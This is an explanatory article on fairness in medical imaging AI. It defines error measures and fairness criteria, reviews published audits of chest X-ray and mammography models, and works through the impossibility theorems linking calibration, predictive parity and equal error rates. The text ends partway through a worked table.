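# Fairness guarantees for medical imaging AI: why none exists and what certification would require

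## What would a fairness guarantee for a medical imaging model say?

Medical imaging models use an image, such as a chest X-ray, mammogram, skin photograph or retinal scan, to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Hospitals use or are testing them to move urgent scans up the queue, to assist radiologists, and to act as one of the two independent readers that many breast screening programmes require. The models make mistakes, which can affect some patient groups more than others. A patient group is a set of patients who share a recorded attribute, such as sex, age band, race, skin type or insurance, or a combination of these. A fairness guarantee would be a statement, with its assumptions listed, that a specified fairness condition holds across those groups, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

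A fairness guarantee would have to specify which errors count, at which setting of the model, and among which patients. Without those details, "equally accurate for men and women" has no definite meaning.

### From an image to a call

Most imaging models are neural networks. Developers feed the network many images with known diagnoses and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. For a new image, the network does a long chain of arithmetic on the pixel values to produce one number, the score. Someone picks a decision threshold, and the model labels every image that scores at or above it positive.

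ProFound AI, a commercial mammography product, gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme and found that a threshold of 23 gave the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged). At that threshold, the product flagged 18.6% of the examinations and 109 of the 130 cancers. With a separate threshold for each of the three makes of mammography machine, it flagged only 12.7% of the examinations and 111 of the cancers. The model and the images were the same both times, so any claim about a model's errors depends on the threshold as well as the model.

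To define the measures, suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients one of four scores, and the threshold is 40%.

| Score | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 24 | positive |
| 40% | 110 | 44 | 66 | positive |
| 10% | 130 | 13 | 117 | negative |
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 | negative |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 170 positive |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as positive (36 + 44 = 80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies as positive (24 + 66 = 90 of 900, or 10%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive classifications that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%). All of these measures depend on a reference standard, the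 diagnosis that testers treat as the truth.

Moving the threshold changes every figure except prevalence. At a threshold of 60%, sensitivity drops to 36% and FPR to 2.7%, while PPV rises to 60%. At a threshold of 10%, sensitivity is 93%, FPR is 23% and PPV is 31%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient has the higher score in 76,185 of them and the scores tie in 10,140, so the AUROC is 81,255 / 90,000, or 0.90. Two groups can both have an AUROC of 0.90 but quite different sensitivities at the threshold the hospital uses.

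A model is calibrated if x% of the patients with a score of x% have the disease. The invented model is perfectly calibrated at every score in the table; for example, 36 of the 60 patients who score 60% are ill. Real models are often less well calibrated. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) note that deep learning models tend to produce unreliable probabilities even when they separate sick from healthy patients well. Some scores are not probabilities at all, so a score of 23 need not mean a 23% chance of disease; about 2.6% of the roughly 4,200 Swiss examinations that scored 23 or more showed cancer.

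### What "equal" could mean

Group fairness criteria require one or more of these measures to match across groups. In the notation used here, $Y=1$ means the patient has the disease, $\hat Y=1$ means the model makes a positive call, $A$ is the patient's group, and $a$ and $b$ are any two groups.

Equalised odds is the criterion that sensitivity and FPR are the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as

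$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

The equation compares sensitivities when $y=1$ and FPRs when $y=0$. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equality in only one of the two. Imaging researchers who use it usually have a clinical reason for choosing that one. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* focuses on missed disease, because a screening tool that overlooks illness generally does more harm than one that raises a false alarm. It therefore compares sensitivity for named diseases and FPR for the label "no finding", since a false "no finding" is a missed disease.

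Predictive parity is the criterion that PPV is the same in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a)=P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=b).$$

Equal PPV looks a lot like calibration, but a calibrated score can fail it, as Chouldechova (2017) warns in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that predict criminal reoffending. For example, a second group of 1,000 might have 60 patients who score 40% and 110 who score 60%, the reverse of the first group in the table, with the lower rows unchanged. If the score is calibrated, 24 and 66 of them are ill, so 90 of the 170 positive calls are correct. PPV is then 53%, compared with 47% in the first group, even though the score is calibrated in both.

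Demographic parity is the criterion that the share of positive calls is the same in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b).$$

Requiring a model to flag the same percentage of each group fits diagnosis badly. If 10% of one group and 5% of another have the disease, a flawless model would violate the requirement. Hardt and colleagues also point out that a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. For example, an imaging model could flag 17% of men on good evidence and 17% of women at random.

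Sensitivity should matter most to a patient who has cancer, and PPV to one who has just received a positive result. A guarantee has to name its criterion because, as Chouldechova proved, predictive parity and equal error rates generally conflict when prevalence differs between groups. It also needs a minimum standard of performance, because a model that labels every patient negative satisfies equalised odds.

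Individual fairness requires that similar patients get similar results, whatever group they belong to. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) writes this as $D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$, where $d$ measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand, $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes that person $x$ faces, and $D$ is the distance between two such distributions. Group criteria compare averages, so they can hold while the model treats two near-identical patients differently. Individual fairness is difficult to apply because it depends on $d$. The paper calls access to $d$ one of the most challenging aspects of its framework, and it is not obvious what the agreed distance between two chest X-rays would be.

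One way around this is to compare a patient with an altered version of the same patient. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to redraw chest X-rays as if the patient's recorded attribute were different, then tested whether the diagnostic model's output changed. On synthetic benchmarks, their test caught 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones. It depends on the generator changing only that attribute. Most studies use group criteria instead. In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 papers and found that 93.1% used group fairness and 4.3% used individual fairness.

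### Audit, guarantee, certificate

A fairness audit measures a model's performance in separate patient groups on a particular set of data. It reports past results, for example that sensitivity was 82% for women and 79% for men among the patients tested. Software can compute such gaps automatically, but Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, observe that it cannot determine whether the threshold makes clinical sense or whether a group contains enough patients. Their own audit procedure deliberately ends in a recommendation, such as returning to the data or testing the model elsewhere, rather than a declaration that the model is fair.

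A formal guarantee extends the claim beyond the patients in the test, and it needs assumptions to do so. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, show what the step involves. The auditor names the groups, a performance measure $L$ and a target $\theta$, and defines the disparity for a group $G$ as

$$\epsilon(G)=E[L \mid G]-\theta,$$

the group's average minus the target. The auditor then draws many random resamples from the test data, records how much the estimated disparities vary across all the groups at once, and converts that variation into limits. With 95% probability, say, the limits hold for every named group simultaneously. This works if the test cases are independent draws from the population that the guarantee describes, and if there are many of them, because the 95% is exact only as the sample grows without bound.

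Cherian and Candès call a favourable result of this kind "certification". They hold it to a stricter standard than "flagging" a badly served group, because they consider wrongly certifying fairness more harmful than wrongly flagging a group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the word more loosely, and certifies a model when the confidence interval for the disparity includes zero. Fewer patients mean a wider interval, so a model passes more easily when the group is small.

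A certificate in the ordinary sense is a document in which an accountable body attests that a named model version meets a stated requirement for a stated use. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for testing and inspection, reserves "certification" for attestation by an independent third party; a developer who vouches for its own product issues a "declaration". Under the same vocabulary, an auditor must have the requirement before the audit begins, so a study that measures gaps first and then judges them acceptable would not count as an audit. The issuing body can withdraw its statement if the product no longer meets the requirement. The attestation "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", and its strength depends on the requirement and the evidence behind it.

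### The parts of a complete guarantee

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger studies in the field, tested Google's mammography model in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Its abstract contains a typical audit sentence: "No systematic demographic disparities were observed." A complete guarantee has nine parts, and this sentence hints at only one, the groups, with the word "demographic". The rest of the paper supplies much more.

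| Part | What it fixes | What Kelly and colleagues report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact software | Version 1.2 |
| Use | The disease, the type of image and the model's role in the clinic | Independent reader in breast screening |
| Threshold | The score at which a call becomes positive | Set for each site, then changed during live testing |
| Criterion | The measure that must match | Sensitivity and specificity, model against human reader |
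| Groups | The patients to compare | Groups by age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density, among others |
| Margin | The largest acceptable difference between groups | 5% between model and human reader; none between groups |
| Population | The patients and places that the claim covers | 115,973 women screened at five NHS services in 2015–2016 |
| Confidence | The probability that the claim is right | 95% intervals for individual groups |
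| Period of validity | The date or event that ends the claim | None; they call for continuous monitoring |

The margin is the most important gap. Kelly and colleagues compared the model with the first human reader within each group, so a model that reproduced the reader's own inequalities would have passed. Even on that comparison, the model failed the 5% margin for sensitivity among women from the most deprived tenth of areas and women of mixed ethnicity. Both groups had few cancers, which, as Kelly and colleagues rightly say, limits any conclusion in either direction.

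The threshold also matters for fairness, so a finding of "no disparities" at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at another. In live testing at two screening services, the model at first recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team moved the threshold after about two weeks. The same study found that the model somewhat overcalled Asian women and women aged 50 to 59, mostly at thresholds outside the range in use.

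Other audits leave different terms unspecified. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* reports an AUROC of 0.80 for White women and 0.75 for South Asian women, with "no statistically significant differences" between White women and other groups. AUROC involves no threshold, and without a margin nobody can say whether a gap of 0.05 is acceptable. The field has no agreed margin. *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes the radiologist Paul Yi on the lack of consensus about how to define bias statistically and how large a bias must be to be clinically significant.

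Some of the nine parts are routine. For instance, device makers already write down the intended use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, publishes a form that limits one product to adult chest X-rays and to two suspected findings: fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. The open question is whether anyone has supplied all nine parts for a model in clinical use, and if not, why not.

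Such a guarantee faces several obstacles. Fairness criteria conflict when disease prevalence differs between groups, so somebody has to choose among them. Many groups include too few patients with the disease to show that a difference is small. The diagnoses and group records used in an audit can be wrong. Patients, scanners, disease patterns and labelling differ between the test data and the place of use, which is known as distribution shift. Existing mathematical certificates cover narrower claims than clinicians need. Equal error rates do not ensure equal care after the scan. Certification also requires a regulator or certification body that demands this evidence and checks it.

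## What have fairness audits of imaging models found?

The best-known fairness audits of imaging models use chest X-rays from the same few public datasets. Two of these datasets, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, record patients' race. Researchers usually train their own model on these images and then compare its errors between patient groups. Most of these audits find gaps, but they differ on which groups have worse results, whether the model or the mix of test patients causes the gaps, and what would remove them.

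### The early findings

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often chest X-ray models classify ill patients as healthy. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images). They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate (FPR) for the label "no finding".

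In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was even higher for some patients in more than one of these groups. For example, the models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. The models also produced fewer false alarms for the same groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues inferred that the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy, because a model that was only less accurate on their X-rays would make more errors of both kinds.

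The same study's results on the NIH dataset complicate this finding, because men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates there. The data may explain this, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illness its institutes are studying. The results also depended on the measure. The models favoured some of the groups they underdiagnosed when the measure was how often a "no finding" label was correct. That rate was higher for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, because those groups had less disease to miss.

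Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, raised the possibility that models treat groups differently because they can recognise which group a patient belongs to. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Most radiologists assume this is impossible. The team looked for an ordinary explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of the image, and some could do so from images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that this ability "creates an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging".

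The risk is indirect, though, because a network that can predict race does not necessarily use it to diagnose. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explained why the usual test can't show whether it does. The tester freezes a disease model and trains a new final layer to predict race from the model's internal features. If the layer succeeds, the features contain information about race, but the disease output may not depend on that information. Models also can't predict race equally well from every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but poorer predictions of race. The race predictions transferred badly between institutions and seemed to depend on medical differences that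 are more common in some racial groups.

Glocker and colleagues also audited the disease models themselves. They applied a single threshold to all patients, which gave an FPR of 20% over the whole test population. They then resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. These are their results on MIMIC-CXR.

| Label | Measure | White | Asian | Black |
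| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| No finding | Sensitivity | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| No finding | FPR | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| No finding | FPR, redrawn test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lung | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lung | Sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Fluid around the lung | FPR | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Fluid around the lung | FPR, redrawn test set | 22% | 22% | 16% |

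The AUROCs are almost the same, but the model labelled 25% of X-rays from Black patients with disease "no finding", compared with 19% for White patients. It also correctly identified a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy White patients. Glocker and colleagues describe this as performing differently rather than worse. Most of the "no finding" gap closed in the redrawn test set, though the gap for fluid around the lung persisted. A model trained on the other hospital's images produced much the same gaps, so the researchers suspect that the gaps come more from the make-up of the test patients than from anything the model learned.

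This is good evidence that not every gap is a bias the network has learned. But the original test set reflects the people who came to that hospital, and ill Black patients there were more likely to get a false "no finding", whatever the cause.

### Are radiologists any more even-handed?

A model's gap matters less if the doctors it assists have the same gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared doctors' gaps with those of CheXzero, a network trained on chest X-rays and their written reports, without separate disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, CheXzero measures whether an image is closer to the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" or to "The patient has no pneumonia".

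CheXzero and three radiologists assessed 666 images from CheXpert. The model matched or beat the radiologists overall, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94 for each of three findings. The researchers compared the share of disease missed between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, between White and Black patients, and between White men and Black women. CheXzero's gaps between groups were much larger than the radiologists' average gaps, especially for the combination of race and sex.

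The size of those gaps is uncertain. About 5% of all CheXpert images come from Black patients, so if the test set was typical, it held about 36 such images, counting both men and women, with and without disease. Three radiologists are also a small sample. Because each gap was measured at a single threshold, the comparison can't show whether CheXzero read some patients' X-rays less well or only scored them lower.

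The model also had gaps between groups on larger datasets, though most of these had no radiologists to compare it with. In MIMIC-CXR, its rate of false "no finding" results was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the researchers looked at 48 findings for which the model had no labelled training examples. The share of cases it missed differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. The most extreme gaps may be unreliable. For example, a 100-point age gap for breathing tubes in the neck is based on 163 images from patients of all ages.

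The researchers also tried naming the patient's group in the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for some labels but not for pneumonia. An ordinary model trained on disease labels had larger gaps than CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR but generally smaller ones on the four other datasets. Which of two models has the larger gaps can therefore change between hospitals.

### One contest with two fairest models

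The order can also change on a single set of patients. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which collects images for research, ran a contest for models that use a chest X-ray to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 24. Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, audited the best model from each of the nine final teams on 814 patients. They compared each of 12 patient groups with the largest group of the same kind, for example Black patients with White patients.

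They applied three tests. The first compared how well the model's scores agreed with the radiologists' scores, using quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The other two divided patients into those with milder and those with more serious disease. The second test flagged a group if its sensitivity differed from the comparison group's by more than 10 percentage points, and the third flagged a group if the average of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate exceeded 10 points.

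The winning model had no flagged groups on kappa but three on each of the two error-rate tests. The runner-up, with the same AUROC of 0.95, had one flagged group on kappa and none on the error-rate tests. A hospital choosing the fairer model would pick the winner by kappa and the runner-up by either error-rate test.

Part of this conflict comes from the pass rules. The kappa test flagged only statistically significant differences, so it could easily miss bias in a small group. The error-rate tests used the estimated gap, however uncertain, so a small group could fail by chance, and only 33 of the patients were 85 or older. Drukker and colleagues note that if the whole confidence interval had to fall inside the limits, they could generally have excluded bias only for ethnicity and for a two-way split that combined race with ethnicity.

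Even so, seven of the nine models failed the sensitivity test for Black patients, and seven failed it for patients under 30. Eight agreed less with the radiologists on patients over 75.

### Gaps in ranking and gaps at the threshold

Unequal error rates can arise in two ways that need different repairs. The invented model from the first section gave 1,000 patients scores of 60%, 40%, 10% or 1%. If it gave a second group with exactly the same illnesses half of each score (30%, 20%, 5% or 0.5%), the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would still be 0.90. At the shared threshold of 40%, however, the model would flag nobody in the second group, and sensitivity would drop from 80% to zero. A threshold of 20% for that group would restore the sensitivity of 80% and the FPR of 10% without retraining.

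Suppose instead that the model's scores have the same distribution for ill and healthy patients in the second group. The AUROC for that group is then 0.5. Every threshold flags equal proportions of the ill and the healthy, so changing the threshold can't help these patients, and they need a better model.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of gap occurs in practice. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, and built 133 models from 13 existing encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. In each model, a simple classifier then turned those numbers into a score for one finding. Nine of the encoders, each applied to 13 findings, gave 117 chest X-ray models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, chosen to give a sensitivity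 of 80% on separate images.

The best and worst groups' results will differ a little even if a model serves every group equally well, because each result comes from a limited sample. To measure this variation, the team redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times. They counted a difference as significant only if chance would rarely produce one as large, after correcting for the number of models tested. They found significant differences between race groups within each of the two hospitals that record race.

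| Difference between race groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant sensitivity difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant FPR difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR difference, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Median FPR difference expected by chance, per 100 | 4 | 3 |
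| Median AUROC difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Typical AUROC difference needed for significance, before the correction | 0.082 | 0.065 |

The race groups clearly differed in false positives at the shared threshold, but not clearly in ranking. A low false positive rate was not an advantage in itself. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as random ordering would produce. Among patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13 of every 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. Of every 100 X-rays that showed the finding, they caught 50 for Hispanic patients and 70 for White patients. A shift in scores would cause this combination of more false alarms for White patients and more missed disease for Hispanic patients. The link between low false positive rates and low sensitivity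 was weaker in CheXpert, where it appeared in 48 models against an expected 39.

Changing the encoder had almost no effect on the size of these gaps. The team built another 299 models, using encoders it had trained in various ways and one with random, untrained settings. The median FPR difference within hospitals was 9.6 per 100 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, 9.3 for the random encoder and 9.2 for the public ones. This is evidence against the popular idea that balanced training data will remove such gaps, although the classifier on top of the balanced encoder still learned from the ordinary mix of patients.

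Two common auditing practices produced misleading results. The first was pooling the hospitals, which made race differences in AUROC significant in 40 of the 117 models, although neither hospital alone had shown any. The hospitals' racial mixes differ (all 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston), so an apparent difference between races can be a difference between hospitals. The second was treating several X-rays of one patient as independent. When the team shuffled race labels at random among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that counted images still found a significant FPR gap 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that resampled whole patients.

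The pattern for race did not hold for every attribute. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the threshold would not be enough to serve all ages equally well. AUROC differed significantly by sex in only one of five datasets, mostly in detecting an enlarged heart. Differences in AUROC by insurance disappeared once the team compared patients of similar age.

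Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a difference which is not significant "has not been shown to be absent". Their own figures strongly support this warning. In one experiment, they shuffled the race labels and then added random noise to the smallest group's scores. When the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.078, the test detected it 64% of the time. At a gap of 0.042, the test detected it 25% of the time. A moderate ranking gap would therefore usually have gone unnoticed in any one model. The test also found no significant difference in sensitivity, even though a shifted threshold should change sensitivity along with FPR. This is probably because fewer X-rays show a given finding than don't. The study makes a strong case that threshold gaps between races are common, but it does not establish that the models rank all races equally well. Establishing that would take a margin fixed in advance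 and far more patients.

The team did not test new thresholds. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that a commercial tool for adults performed better on children after researchers chose new thresholds for them. Separate thresholds for racial groups are harder to justify. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, that the number of thresholds multiplies with every attribute added, and that self-reported race has no sharp boundaries. If the model also ranks patients more accurately in one group than in another, making both error rates equal can mean deliberately worsening the results for one group.

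### Products in clinical use

All the models so far, apart from the children's X-ray tool, come from research. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) looked for results by demographic group for radiology products that hospitals can buy. They found 545 validation studies of 252 products up to November 2024. Only 77 studies, covering 52 products, gave both results and patient numbers for groups defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity, and eight of these did so for race or ethnicity. They found no significant rise in such reporting over the years. By comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues audited 432 research models in a single paper.

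Good overall results can hide poor performance in a subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculate that a product with a sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 66% for women, if women make up 47% of the patients and every missed case is a woman. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the same overall figure is compatible with a sensitivity of zero, although nobody expects a real product to be that bad.

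Some of the largest product audits are in mammography. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) simulated using a commercial system as the second reader for 306,839 examinations at three UK screening centres. A second human looked at the images when the system and the first human reader disagreed. In every age, breast density and ethnicity group, the number of cancers found was within 5% of the number found by two human readers.

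Like the NHS study by Kelly and colleagues, this audit compares AI with human readers within each group, not one group with another. The human readers had found 9.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations of White women and 8.0 for other women. With the AI system, the figures were 9.6 or 9.7, depending on the workflow, and 7.9. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because it depends on how common cancer is in each. The data on ethnicity came from one centre, and the manufacturer's staff were among the authors. The audit is reassuring about replacing some human reading with this product, but it does not establish whether the product serves White and other women equally well.

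*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* found less even results in patients with earlier breast surgery or with biopsy clips, small markers left in the breast after a sample is taken. Among patients with clips only, White patients accounted for 65% of the correct negative results but 53% of the false positives. The underlying counts give a false positive rate of about 6% for White patients and 10% for everyone else. The comparison is not adjusted for age, and the patients with false positives were older.

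Gaps do not always favour White patients. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that a research mammography model missed abnormalities somewhat more often in White patients, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes three trials of AEYE-DS, a product that screens for eye damage from diabetes. The first trial found no significant effect of sex, race or age on sensitivity or specificity. Its overall sensitivity was 92.98%, which corresponds to 53 of 57 patients with the disease, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 97%. With only 57 patients divided by race, a serious gap in sensitivity could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

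Skin products, like retinal ones, fall outside the radiology count by Walston and colleagues. The evidence from skin research is unsettled. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type, but their test typically needed a gap of 0.074 to reach significance, so it could have missed the 0.07 gap reported in the meta-analysis.

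An audit establishes how one model performed at one threshold on one dataset. This is useful because a large gap is a reason to stop and investigate, but separate audits do not readily combine into a broader claim. Alluhaibi examined five studies that defined their disparities clearly enough to compare, but could not pool them because the definitions did not match. Testing many models on the same patients does not produce a guarantee either. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 648 patients to audit 18 open-source models that outline brain tumours. Newer models tended to perform more evenly, but none came with a formal guarantee.

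A result also depends on which patients the testers used to set the threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three AI systems using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to the whole screening population. False positive rates rose by 130% to 232%.

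## Which fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time?

When a disease is more common in one patient group than in another, no realistic model can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. More test data cannot remove this conflict, and a better model can only reduce it. The conflict emerged in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants in the US will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that a fallible tool with equal PPV must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in this data (51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants).

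### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose a group has $N$ patients and prevalence $p$. Then $Np$ patients have the disease, and the model correctly flags $Np \times \text{sensitivity}$ of them. The other $N(1-p)$ are healthy, and the model wrongly flags $N(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$ of them. PPV is the correct share of all positive calls, so there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false calls for every correct one. Multiplying the correct calls by that ratio gives the false calls:

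$$N(1-p)\times \text{FPR} = Np \times \text{sensitivity} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

Dividing both sides by $N(1-p)$ gives Chouldechova's equation:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{sensitivity}.$$

If a model has the same sensitivity and the same PPV in two groups, the only term on the right side of the equation that can differ is $p/(1-p)$, the odds of having the disease. The FPR must therefore be higher in the group where the disease is more common. The only exceptions are a model that makes no false positives and a model that never detects the disease.

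In this example, the model has equal error rates in two groups, but the disease is twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the disease (prevalence) | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Correct positive calls (sensitivity) | 80 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| False positive calls (FPR) | 90 (10%) | 95 (10%) |
| PPV | 47% | 30% |
| Share of positive calls | 17% | 13.5% |

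Equalised odds holds, but a positive call is much less reliable in group B. To raise PPV there to 47% with the same 40 correct calls, the model could make only 45 false ones, an FPR of 4.7%. Raising the threshold would not achieve this, because it would also lose some of the 40 correct calls. The model would have to separate ill from healthy patients better in group B than in group A. Equalising PPV while keeping the FPR at 10% is impossible, since it would take a sensitivity of 169%.

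Demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive calls in each group, also conflicts with equal error rates when prevalence differs. At prevalence $p$, that share is $\text{FPR} + p(\text{sensitivity} - \text{FPR})$, so the groups' shares can match only if sensitivity equals FPR. Such a model flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate, so its calls don't help distinguish them.

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) extends the result to the number of positive calls per ill patient, which is 1.7 in group A and 2.7 in group B. If prevalence differs between groups, equalising any one of error rates, predictive values or this ratio makes the other two unequal. The proof also applies to human judgement, so replacing the model with a radiologist would not remove the conflict. Miconi also warns against using the theorem to excuse real injustice, since a gap can be far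 larger than the arithmetic requires.

The unavoidable gap in PPV is sometimes small. In the UK study by Oberije and colleagues, human readers found cancer at rates of 9.9 per 1,000 for White women and 8.0 per 1,000 for others. If prevalence matched those rates, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 4% in both groups would have a PPV of 16.7% for White women and 13.9% for the others, a gap of about three percentage points.

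### The same conflict in risk scores

Some models give the doctor a risk score instead of a decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for these models in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for ill patients across groups, and equal average scores for healthy patients across groups. The last two are a version of equalised odds that needs no threshold. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same disease prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

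The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of healthy patients and $y$ the average score of ill ones. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its prevalence, so

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

If the averages match across groups, the same $x$ and $y$ must satisfy this equation for both groups. With prevalences of 10% and 5%, $x$ must equal both $(1-y)/9$ and $(1-y)/19$. This is possible only when $y=1$ and $x=0$, so every ill patient scores 100% and every healthy patient scores 0%. When prevalence is equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One solution gives every patient the same score, so equal prevalence does not ensure a useful model.

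In this example, the invented model from the first section scores two groups. Group A is the same 1,000 patients as before, and group C is a new group with a prevalence of 5%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Score | Group A: patients | Group A: ill | Group C: patients | Group C: ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 5 | 3 |
| 40% | 110 | 44 | 65 | 26 |
| 10% | 130 | 13 | 130 | 13 |
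| 1% | 700 | 7 | 800 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

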